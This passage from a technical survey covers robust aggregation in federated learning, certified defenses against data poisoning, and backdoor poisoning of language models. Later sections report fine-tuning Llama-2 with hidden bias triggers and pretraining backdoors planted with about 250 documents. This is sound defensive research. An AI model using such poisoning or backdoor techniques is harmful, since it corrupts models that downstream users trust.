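Honest participants' gradients may not counteract a backdoor at all. The convergence theorems concern the average loss on honest participants' data. If none of that data contains the trigger, a backdoored model can have the same loss as a clean one, so a guarantee about that loss does not rule out a backdoor. The backdoored detectors in *BadNets*, for example, performed normally on clean images.

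Chen, Zhang and Huang also treat backdoors as a separate, targeted kind of attack and limit their analysis to attacks on overall performance. A small κ is therefore not evidence that a rule stops backdoors.

Robust aggregation still restricts how an attacker can plant a backdoor. While attackers are a minority, the coordinate-wise median keeps every parameter of the combined update within the range of the honest values. An attacker therefore cannot, in one round, make a large change to a parameter on which honest participants agree. This rules out crude attacks, such as a single huge update that overwrites the model.

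But the restriction applies to each round separately, and the attacker may have thousands of rounds. It can spread the change over many parameters and rounds, staying within the variation among honest participants each time. Honest training may undo some of the change, but no theorem about the honest loss guarantees this. Even with one malicious participant among 100, the lower limit on κ allows an error of 0.1 standard deviations per round for the best possible rule. Whether that is enough to plant a particular backdoor depends on the model, the trigger and the number of rounds, none of which appear in κ.

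## What happens when the assumed bound is wrong

The trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and nearest-neighbor mixing all take the number of malicious participants as an input, which the server has to guess. Below, f is the true number and f̂ is the guess. If the guess is too low, some rules provide no protection. If it is too high, the guarantee still holds but accuracy drops, especially when honest participants hold very different data.

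### Guessing too low

In the earlier example of ten thermometers in a room at 20 degrees, a server designed for one malicious thermometer can drop the highest and lowest readings and average the other eight. If the attacker controls only the thermometer with the lowest reading and makes it report 1,000 degrees, the server drops that report and gets 20.1 degrees. If the attacker also makes the next-lowest thermometer report 1,000, the server drops only one of the false reports and averages the other with seven honest readings, which gives 142.6 degrees. Two reports of a million degrees would give about 125,000.

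Krum can fail too, though less obviously. Suppose the server assumes f̂ = 10, but 20 of the 100 participants are malicious. The 80 honest participants send 0, 19 of the malicious ones send 1,000, and the last sends 100. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 88 nearest neighbors and selects the update with the smallest total. An honest update has only 79 neighbors at distance zero, so its total also includes the squared distances to the 100 and to eight of the 1,000s, which add up to 8.01 million. The update of 100 has 80 neighbors at distance 100 and eight at distance 900, for a total of 7.28 million, so Krum selects it. The attackers can multiply the values they send by any factor, and Krum's output grows by the same factor. With f̂ = 20, Krum would have counted 78 neighbors, given every honest update a total of zero, and selected 0.

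In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen and colleagues use the trimmed mean to prove that a rule can be robust to f̂ malicious participants but have no finite κ (the limit on its squared error relative to the honest variance) for any larger number. The median doesn't use f̂, so it keeps its guarantee whenever fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

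They also show that the damage can extend from a single round to all of training. In the problem they construct, the honest participants' loss grows without limit from any starting model and with any constant step size, even though it meets a condition under which ordinary training normally finds the best model.

### Guessing too high

A rule that is robust to f̂ malicious participants is also robust to any smaller number. But it must be able to ignore any f̂ participants who disagree with the rest, even if they are honest.

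For example, suppose that 20 of 100 participants send 1, the other 80 send 0, and f̂ is 20. All 20 who sent 1 could be malicious, in which case the honest updates would have zero variance and a rule with any finite κ would have to output exactly 0. Now suppose that only ten participants are malicious, all of whom sent 0. The honest mean is then 20/90, or 0.22, but the server receives the same updates and must still output 0. The squared error is 0.29 times the honest variance, so κ must be at least 0.29.

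In general, this argument gives κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

| Assumed number f̂, out of 100 | Lowest possible κ, no attackers | Lowest possible κ, 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 45 | 0.82 | 1.0 |

A server that prepares for 45 attackers when there are none may therefore be off by 0.9 standard deviations of the honest updates (the square root of 0.82), while a plain average would have had no error. According to a result that Chen and colleagues cite, the trimmed mean reaches the limit when there are no attackers, so no other rule with the same f̂ has a better guarantee then.

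A server that uses the median does not have to guess how many participants are malicious. The median is always equivalent to a trimmed mean with a very cautious guess, which is f̂ = 49 for 100 participants.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any f up to f̂, Krum with mixing has a κ of at most 84 times the lower limit. This result shows how fast the best possible error grows with f̂, but the factor of 84 leaves the size of that error very uncertain.

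More training does not remove this error. For any rule built for f̂, there are problems in which the average squared gradient of the honest loss stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) in the long run, unless the model never changes. G² is the limit on how much honest gradients may differ. In the proof's construction, the malicious participants train exactly as honest ones would. The model still converges to the solution that suits the majority and ignores f̂ honest participants, so all of the error comes from the server's caution in setting f̂.

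Wang and colleagues report that their truncated-quadratic rule stays robust even if the server always assumes that about half of the participants are malicious. This is consistent with the lower limit on κ, because a rule's κ can be finite without being small. With f̂ = 49 and ten attackers among 100 participants, any rule robust to 49 attackers has a κ of at least 1.2.

### How much each mistake cost in a test

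Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 participants, using a trimmed mean and varying f̂ from 0 to 7. All participants were honest in half of the tests, and four sent random numbers in the other half. The table shows the accuracy for the least and most even splits of the images among participants.

| Assumed number f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | 4 attackers, very uneven data | 4 attackers, nearly even data |
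|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, a guess of three was nearly as bad as no defense, even though the attackers only sent random numbers.

Overestimating the number of attackers lowered accuracy much more when participants held very different images. Assuming seven attackers (f̂ = 7) instead of none lowered it by 22 percentage points in that case, compared with 2.4 points when the images were similar. With very different images and f̂ = 7, accuracy was about the same with four attackers as with none, so trimming honest updates accounts for nearly all of the 22-point loss.

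The same figures show when protection is worthwhile on average. Suppose an operator believes there are either four attackers or none, and chooses between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4. Choosing f̂ = 4 gives higher expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is above 3% with nearly even data, or above 28% with very uneven data. A more skillful attack would change these thresholds, and an operator may care more about avoiding a ruined model than about average accuracy.

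### Estimators that do not need the corruption level

A defender can run an estimator at a series of assumed corruption levels and combine the answers, instead of choosing a single level. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes how to do this with any estimator that guarantees a known maximum error when the true level is no higher than the assumed one.

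Suppose the true temperature of a room is 20 degrees and 8% of a large set of readings are false. The defender knows neither number and runs the estimator four times.

| Assumed level | Estimate | Maximum error if the level is high enough | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 to 26.0 |
| 20% | 21.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 to 23.0 |
| 10% | 20.6 | 1.0 | 19.6 to 21.6 |
| 5% | 23.0 | 0.5 | 22.5 to 23.5 |

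The first three levels are above 8%, so their ranges all contain the true temperature and must overlap. The defender works down the table as long as all the ranges so far have a point in common. The first three share the range from 19.6 to 21.6, but the fourth range lies outside it, so the defender stops and picks any temperature in the shared range. The error is at most 2 degrees, which is twice the maximum error at the 10% level.

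This result can hold even when a wrong range goes undetected. If the estimate at 5% had been 21.5, its range of 21.0 to 22.0 would have overlapped with the others, and the defender would have picked a temperature between 21.0 and 21.6. That temperature and the true one would both still lie in the range for 10%, so they would differ by at most 2 degrees.

Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below two if it uses only these estimates and their maximum errors. In many dimensions, finding a point that all the ranges share can be hard, so they also give a version that only compares the distances between pairs of estimates and has a factor of three.

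Going from just under 50% to 0.1% takes only about 66 runs if each level is the previous one divided by 1.1. The gaps between levels add roughly 10% to the error in typical problems.

As the paper's title indicates, the algorithm doesn't need to know the corruption level. But the guarantee still requires that level to be below the original estimator's breakdown point, which is at most one half. The defender no longer has to choose between 5% and 20%, but still has to rule out that 60% of the readings are false, because all the ranges might then agree on a temperature that the attacker chose.

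The defender also doesn't learn how accurate the answer is, as Luo and Gao's result on confidence intervals would suggest. In the variant above, the defender would have reached the 5% level without any sign that 8% of the readings were false.

### When the spread of the data is unknown too

The method requires knowing the maximum error at each assumed corruption level, and when estimating a mean, this error usually depends on how widely the honest data vary. Jain and colleagues show that a defender needs a bound on at least one of the corruption level and the spread of the honest data.

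In one example, 90% of the values are 0 and the rest are all the same larger number. If the honest values are all 0 and the others are false, the honest data have no spread and an ideal estimator would answer 0. If every value is honest, an ideal estimator would answer a tenth of the larger number. The data are identical in both cases, so no estimator can give the ideal answer in both.

Chen and colleagues derive their lower limit on κ from the same kind of example, with 20 participants sending 1 and 80 sending 0. Their definition of robustness requires the error to shrink with the honest variance, whatever that variance is, so the rule has no outside information about the spread. This is why f̂ matters so much in their setting but can be left out in Jain and colleagues'. Federated learning is usually closer to Chen and colleagues' setting, which is the harder one, because the server has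 no access to the participants' data and it is difficult to estimate how much honest updates should vary. Jain and colleagues also limit their result to estimation and leave open whether it extends to regression and gradient descent.

### Testing estimators at the wrong level

In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) kept the true corruption level at 20%, varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%, and compared estimators of the mean on four combinations of data and corruption. Most estimators performed almost identically at every assumed level.

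Some of them could hardly have done otherwise, because the comparison included methods such as the median that have no such setting. Five methods did use the assumed level:

| Method | What the assumed level controls | Effect of a wrong level |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue filtering | A small allowance in the test for outliers | Almost none |
| Quantum entropy scoring | How many points to remove in each pass | Almost none, but a version that can stop early did worse at low levels |
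| Projected gradient descent | How much of the data the method may ignore | Worse at levels below 20% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | How much to remove in total | Worse at higher levels in two of the four tests |
| A simplified method of Lee and Valiant | How much to remove in total | Worse at higher levels in two of the four tests |

The first two methods find the direction in which the data vary most and keep removing points until this variation is no larger than honest data should produce. If the assumed level is low, quantum entropy scoring removes fewer points in each pass but makes more passes. The last two methods remove a preset amount, so a high assumed level makes them discard honest data.

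These results are consistent with the theorem that a trimmed mean can fail completely when the assumed level is too low. The theorem concerns the worst possible attack, whereas Anderson and Phillips used fixed kinds of corruption that did not adapt to the estimator's setting. In two of the four tests, the false points lay in a cluster about as far from the true mean as a typical honest point. With 500 dimensions and independent coordinates of equal spread, that distance is about 22 times the standard deviation of one coordinate. False points that make up 20% of the data then shift even a plain mean by only about 4.5 standard deviations, which limited the error a bad setting could cause. An attacker who knew that the server trimmed only 1% from each end could send enormous values and push the trimmed mean arbitrarily far.

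The study therefore shows that assuming too low a corruption level can be harmless, but it cannot show that doing so is generally safe. It also supports Jain and colleagues' point about the two kinds of bound, because the methods that tolerated a wrong corruption level relied instead on an estimate of the honest spread.

The estimate of the spread can also be wrong. In another test, Anderson and Phillips estimated the average of numerical representations of cat pictures when 10% of the pictures showed dogs. Eigenvalue filtering failed badly at every dataset size, even though they set the assumed level to the correct 10%. They attribute its poor results on such data to its sensitivity to the true spread. Quantum entropy scoring uses the same rough estimate of the spread but came close to the average of the cat pictures alone.

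### When the model builder is the attacker

Outsiders who want to plant a backdoor have to keep the poisoned share of the training data small, or the developer may notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason earlier work mostly tested attacks and defenses with at most 5% of the data poisoned. The paper considers a different attacker, who builds a model with a hidden bias and shares it on a public platform, where the victims download it. This attacker can poison as much of the training data as they like, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to them.

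The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available language model, to express a bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning examples. These percentages exclude the much larger body of text on which the model had already trained. Another language model then rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13.

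They tested two defenses. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activations change more consistently from one layer to the next. CleanGen compares the suspect model's output with a second, clean model's and replaces suspicious words during generation. The table shows the average scores over the three topics for the basic version of the strongest attack, in which the topic itself is the trigger.

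| Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | No defense | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

CROW reduced the bias somewhat at 5%, but at the three higher shares the model was more negative after CROW than before, so a test at 5% alone would have been misleading. CROW also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to about 40%. CleanGen's result at 5% was a good guide to its results at the higher shares.

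A different attack, which used ordinary fine-tuning, had no visible effect with 5% poisoned data but raised the average score to 0.42 with 100%. CROW then brought the score back down to 0.11. Das and colleagues conclude that, across all the attacks, the poisoned share has only a minimal effect on how well a backdoor resists removal. A defense may therefore still work above the share at which researchers tested it, but CROW's record against the strongest attack shows that this is not guaranteed.

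CleanGen works without a limit on the poisoned share because it relies on a trusted model, much as semi-verified learning relies on a few trusted examples. These tests used an ideal trusted model, the same one the attacker had started from. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown builder may not have a clean version to compare it with, and running two models at once doubles the computation.

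## How many poisoned examples certified training tolerates

The tests of CROW and CleanGen measured two defenses against particular attacks, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a budget. For poisoned training data, researchers usually state this budget as a number of examples. If a prediction has a certificate of 20, no attacker who changes 20 or fewer training examples can alter it. Some methods calculate this number for each prediction after training, so the developer doesn't have to guess a budget beforehand, which a trimmed mean requires. But the developer still needs another reason to believe that the attacker controls at most 20 examples.

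Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which the certificate is at least r. If certified accuracy at r = 100 is 91%, no attack using 100 examples can reduce accuracy on the test inputs below 91%.

### Proved bounds and known attacks

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes in the training data that will alter a given prediction. Its example is a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the model approves their loan.

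The exact number of poisoned examples an attack needs is usually too hard to compute. A certificate gives a lower bound, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate covers up to 9 poisoned examples and the best known attack uses 500, the true number is between 10 and 500. A better attack could lower the upper bound, but no attack can succeed with 9 or fewer unless the proof is wrong or one of its assumptions fails. If a defense has only been tested against known attacks, it has no proven lower bound.

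In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues derived a bound on the damage that any attack could do to a model when outliers are removed from its data before training. According to *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020), this bound is approximate and assumes that the model trains only on examples from a set of acceptable ones. Other filters had no such bound and had only been shown to stop the attacks that researchers had tried. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then showed that attacks designed to evade such filters could get past them.

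The 2017 bound also concerns average accuracy, and it assumes that test inputs resemble the clean training data. A model could satisfy the bound and still misclassify the one input the attacker cares about. The methods below certify individual predictions instead.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defense that works in three steps:

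1. The developer computes a number called a hash from each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of, say, 100 parts. For images, the hash was the sum of the pixel values.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. For each new input, the 100 models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

Suppose 70 models vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog". An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example changes only one part, and so only one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the 40-vote lead by two. The lead therefore survives about 20 insertions or deletions.

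Whether the exact number is 20 or 19 depends on ties. After 20 switches the vote is 50 to 50, and the method then picks whichever class comes first in a fixed list. If "cat" comes first, it still wins, and the certificate is 20. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is 19. In general, it is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up comes first in the list and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the runner-up is the class that gives the smallest result.

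Replacing an example counts as two changes because the old and new examples may be in different parts. A certificate of 20 therefore covers only 10 replacements. Changing a label affects only one part if the hash ignores labels, as it did in these experiments.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples by their position in a list, inserting one example at the top could move every later example into a different part and change all 100 models. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash, because the proof assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part.

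The developer can use the certificate without having a clean dataset. If a vote on the data they received has a certificate of 20, then every dataset within 20 changes of that data gives the same prediction. If the attacker made at most 20 changes, the original clean dataset is one of these. So the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack, although it may still be wrong.

### Published certificates as fractions

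Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. The table shows the largest number of changes at which certified accuracy was at least 50%, using the number of parts that gave the best result. Percentages are shares of the training set.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poisoning | Insertions tolerated | Replacements tolerated |
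|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) | 254 (0.42%) |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 (0.05%) | 10 (0.03%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 (0.02%) | 4 (0.008%) |

These fractions are far smaller than the 10% to 49% that aggregation rules tolerate in federated learning, but the guarantees are different. A bound on κ limits the error in an update but does not guarantee any particular prediction, while these certificates guarantee that the prediction itself will not change.

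The numbers are larger as a share of one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so nine images are 0.18% of a class. GTSRB has 43 classes averaging about 900 images each, so 20 images are about 2% of an average class.

Certified accuracy is also a conservative estimate of accuracy under an attack on many inputs at once, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker has to pick one set, and the changes that alter one prediction may not affect another.

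Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate but leaves fewer examples for each model. A vote among 50 models, for example, can never have a certificate above 25. On MNIST, models trained on about 20 images each were right only 49.5% of the time, but 3,000 of them voting together reached 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 left each model with about 200 images. Accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate fell from 9 to 5, because the models no longer agreed often enough.

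*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several models. One poisoned example can then affect several votes, but the developer decides which models share an example, and some of them will already be voting against the winner. Poisoning those models helps the attacker less, so the attacker can no longer use its whole budget on models that vote for the winner.

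Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the dataset. Predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images were certified to withstand 392 changed labels, or 0.78% of the dataset, and accuracy without poisoning was 89.0%.

### Bagging

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. Jia and colleagues proved that it also certifies predictions against poisoning. On MNIST, they trained 1,000 models on 100 randomly drawn examples each and reached 91.1% certified accuracy against an attacker who could modify, delete or insert 100 examples, equal to 0.17% of the training set.

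The certificate depends on how many samples contain no poisoned examples. If an attacker modifies 100 of 60,000 training examples, a sample of 100 draws misses all of them with probability (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or 84.6%. At worst, the models trained on the other 15.4% of samples all switch their votes from the winning class to the runner-up. The winning class therefore stays ahead if it led by more than 30.7 percentage points.

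An attacker who can only insert examples is weaker here too, and the required lead drops to 18.1 points, because models trained without any poisoned examples still vote in the original proportions. With Deep Partition Aggregation, by contrast, each insertion can change an existing vote.

Bagging counts a modified example as one change, while Deep Partition Aggregation counts it as two. The 509 changes in the table above for Deep Partition Aggregation therefore correspond to 254 modified examples.

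Bagging's certificates are also probabilistic. The vote is defined over every possible sample, but the developer estimates its result from 1,000 of them. Jia and colleagues set the confidence level so that the certificates for all 10,000 test images are correct with at least 99.9% probability. Levine and Feizi's certificates have no such chance of error, and the two researchers report larger median certificates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

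Jia and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn. For any larger number of poisoned examples, there is some learning algorithm with the same vote shares whose winning label would lose its lead. The neural networks they tested might still tolerate more poisoned examples than the bound guarantees.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. This limits both what the model can reveal about that example and what the example can do if it is poisoned.

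Under the standard definition of differential privacy, changing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small term δ. Here ε measures privacy, not the fraction of corrupted data. Developers usually meet this definition by limiting each example's effect on the model and adding random noise during training.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of changed examples grows, because the factors multiply. For r changes, the factor is e^(rε). If ε is 0.3 and the expected error without poisoning is 2%, then, ignoring δ, the guarantee is as follows:

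| Changed examples | Factor | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 10 | 20 | 40% |
| 14 | 67 | None |

Jia and colleagues compared differentially private training with bagging on a smaller task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and ε set to 0.3. With 50 poisoned examples, or 0.38% of the data, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and differential privacy had 0%. The 0% is to be expected, because the factor e^(50ε) in the differential privacy bound is over three million at 50 changes.

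A certified accuracy of zero means only that the proof no longer rules out 50 poisoned examples ruining the private model. A smaller ε would extend the guarantee to more poisoned examples, but it requires more noise, which tends to lower accuracy even without an attack.

### Following the poison through training

The voting methods require many models, but another approach trains only one and calculates how far poisoning could have moved each of its parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have under any permitted attack, and updates these intervals at each training step.

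Suppose a batch has 100 examples, each with a gradient of 0.2 for some parameter, and the attacker can replace five of them. A replacement could have a very large gradient, so the developer clips all gradients to between −1 and 1. The average gradient then lies between (95 × 0.2 − 5)/100 = 0.14 and (95 × 0.2 + 5)/100 = 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter after this step lies in an interval 0.01 wide. The honest examples' gradients depend on the parameter, so at the next step they are uncertain too, and the interval tends to widen. A prediction is certified if it is the same for every combination of parameter values within the final intervals.

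The proof assumes that the attacker can't affect the order of the data, the starting parameters or settings such as the learning rate. It covers five poisoned examples in every batch, but only five in the whole dataset if they could all be in the same batch. With 100 batches of 100 examples, a tolerance of 5% per batch therefore guarantees only 0.05% for the dataset. If the attacker doesn't know the order and the poisoned examples are spread at random, a developer can calculate a larger tolerance that holds with high probability, much as a server can when it draws participants at random.

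The intervals are also wider than necessary because the calculation picks the five most harmful replacements separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to use the same five for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or little training.

In exchange, the method is fast, typically adding less time than a second training run. On MNIST with changed labels, it took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues put the time for Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models at about 20 hours, although Levine and Feizi's timings imply about 8 hours for the label-only version, plus the time to learn features from the images. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every case Sosnin and colleagues tested.

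The intervals gave better guarantees when only the last layer of a model was open to attack. Sosnin and colleagues further trained the last layer of a small network that already recognized abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a new kind of abnormality. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 10%, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this extra training. The guarantee assumes that nobody had poisoned the earlier training.

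A developer can get much tighter bounds by writing the whole training process as equations and yes-or-no variables and having a solver find the worst attack. Sosnin and colleagues tried this on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label. The solver took 54 minutes, while the interval method took 2.2 seconds but gave bounds 22 times as wide in total. The solver's bounds matched the most extreme parameter values found by trying every possible flip.

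Trying every flip is easy when only one label can change, since it takes 128 training runs. With five changed labels there would be about 265 million combinations, and a solver could become useful. But the number of yes-or-no variables in the solver's problem grows with the product of the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with 50 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 10,000, would need on the order of 50 million variables.

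*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* follows the same approach and claims to give the first general framework for ordinary training that is both sound (it never certifies something false) and complete (it certifies everything true). The other certificates in this section are only sound, so their failure to certify a prediction doesn't show that an attack exists.

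| Method | Model | Budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 3,000 networks on MNIST | 509 insertions or deletions, at 50% certified accuracy | About 13.5 hours on one GPU |
| Bagging | 1,000 networks on MNIST | 100 changes of any kind, at 91.1% certified accuracy | 1,000 training runs on 100 examples each |
| Intervals | Last layer of a small image network | About 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000 | Typically less than twice ordinary training |
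| Solver | Ten parameters, 128 training examples | One flipped label | 54 minutes |

### Certificates for backdoors

A backdoor attacker also changes the input at test time, so a certificate for the ordinary input isn't enough. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting defenses still help, assuming the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Suppose such models give a stop sign with a sticker 70 votes for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit". This vote can be certified like any other, and about 20 poisoned examples cannot overturn it.

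The assumption can fail. In tests on retinal scans with no poisoned data, Sosnin and colleagues could no longer guarantee even 50% accuracy once an attacker could change each pixel by 0.009 at test time. Their backdoor certificates have to cover both poisoned training data and test-time changes, so the weaker protection limits the result. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) approaches backdoors through f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

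Researchers have begun to certify generated text as well. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports certificates for software agents' tool calls with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The certificates for CIFAR-10 are tiny, perhaps because the methods are weak or because the task itself limits what any defense can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose the second explanation in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to predict an input correctly, then no defense trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/s poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

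If N/s of a dataset's N examples are poisoned, a random draw of s examples will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs s clean examples therefore has trouble finding enough of them.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equally large groups, one of which is cats. The learner can already sort the images perfectly into these groups, but it has to learn each group's name from the labels. Since one image in ten shows a cat, the learner needs on the order of ten labeled images to get one of a cat. With s = 10, the limit under the conjecture is around 5,000 poisoned images.

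An attacker can reach its goal with exactly 5,000 mislabeled examples by labeling half of the 5,000 cats as dogs and half of the 5,000 dogs as cats. Each group then has 2,500 labels of each kind, so the learner can only guess which group is which. Mislabeling only the cats would not be enough, because the learner could infer from the correctly labeled dogs that "dog" is the other group's name.

With two groups instead of ten, the same attack requires changing half of all the labels. Levine and Feizi came close to this limit on real data. They sorted images of handwritten 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels, then used the labels to name the clusters. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, or 45.8%.

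At the other extreme, a learner can only memorize. Suppose a million records list the categories of 50,000 products, with 20 records for each, and one product's category reveals nothing about another's. A learner needs on the order of 50,000 random records before it is likely to see a given product, so N/s is 20. The attacker needs to change only ten of that product's 20 records, or 0.001% of the dataset, to create a tie.

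Wang and colleagues prove the rule for both kinds of task. They also give a more general argument about two possible worlds in which the correct answers differ. If the data in the two worlds are a total variation distance δ apart, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make the worlds indistinguishable by changing about δN examples, which is about N/s if s is close to 1/δ.

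But s can be much larger than 1/δ, which leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose a learner must decide whether normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of −0.1 or +0.1. Here δ is 0.08, so 1/δ is about 13, but being right 95% of the time takes about 270 clean values. The conjecture would put the limit at around 0.4% of the data. With a large dataset, the median gives the right answer until the attacker has replaced about 4%. This discrepancy grows as the two means get closer, so no constant factor can correct for it. Wang and colleagues' proof for normally distributed classes has the same gap, since it gives only a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. The rule therefore seems too pessimistic for tasks in which many noisy examples each provide a little evidence.

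Their experiments support a different part of the theory, that learners which need less data make better defenses. The researchers trained the models in Deep Partition Aggregation on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, using a better set of alterations than before. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could split the training data into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples tolerated. On GTSRB, the models needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the number of poisoned examples tolerated more than tripled.

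These results show that a defense can benefit from a smaller s, but they don't show that N/s is an upper limit. One comparison did test this. A defense that classifies each image by its nearest neighbors in the training set had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation, at least when low accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture holds, that advantage must come from a learner that needs less data. Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust as the nearest-neighbor defense when Wang and colleagues used nearest neighbors for its individual models.

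For a given task, s does not depend on the size of the dataset. If the conjecture is right, collecting ten times as much data lets a defense tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples, but the tolerable fraction stays near 1/s. Raising that fraction requires a learner that needs fewer examples, such as one that starts from a model pretrained on other data. Pretraining greatly improved the certified accuracy of bagging on CIFAR-10, but Jia and colleagues had to assume that nobody had poisoned the pretraining data.

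## Fraction or absolute number in language-model poisoning

Developers train most language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, which usually starts with fine-tuning, it learns from far smaller sets of examples that show how it should respond.

Researchers studying pretraining attacks used to state the attacker's budget as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data, which was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. If poisoning took the same percentage of the data for every model, large models would be much harder to poison than small ones. Developers often use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. At that ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would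 have to write 260 million of them to reach 0.1%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, can be enough to backdoor a language model. The same 250 documents also worked on a smaller model with a twentieth of the parameters and training data. Later experiments with other backdoors needed more poison, and some failed with 250 documents.

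### 250 documents at four model sizes

In a corpus of fixed size, the number of poisoned documents and their fraction rise together. If doubling the number of poisoned documents makes an attack work better, the cause could be the higher number or the higher fraction. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so they could not separate the two effects. An experiment that does so must also vary the amount of clean data.

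Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each resulting setup with three random seeds.

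The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
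|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
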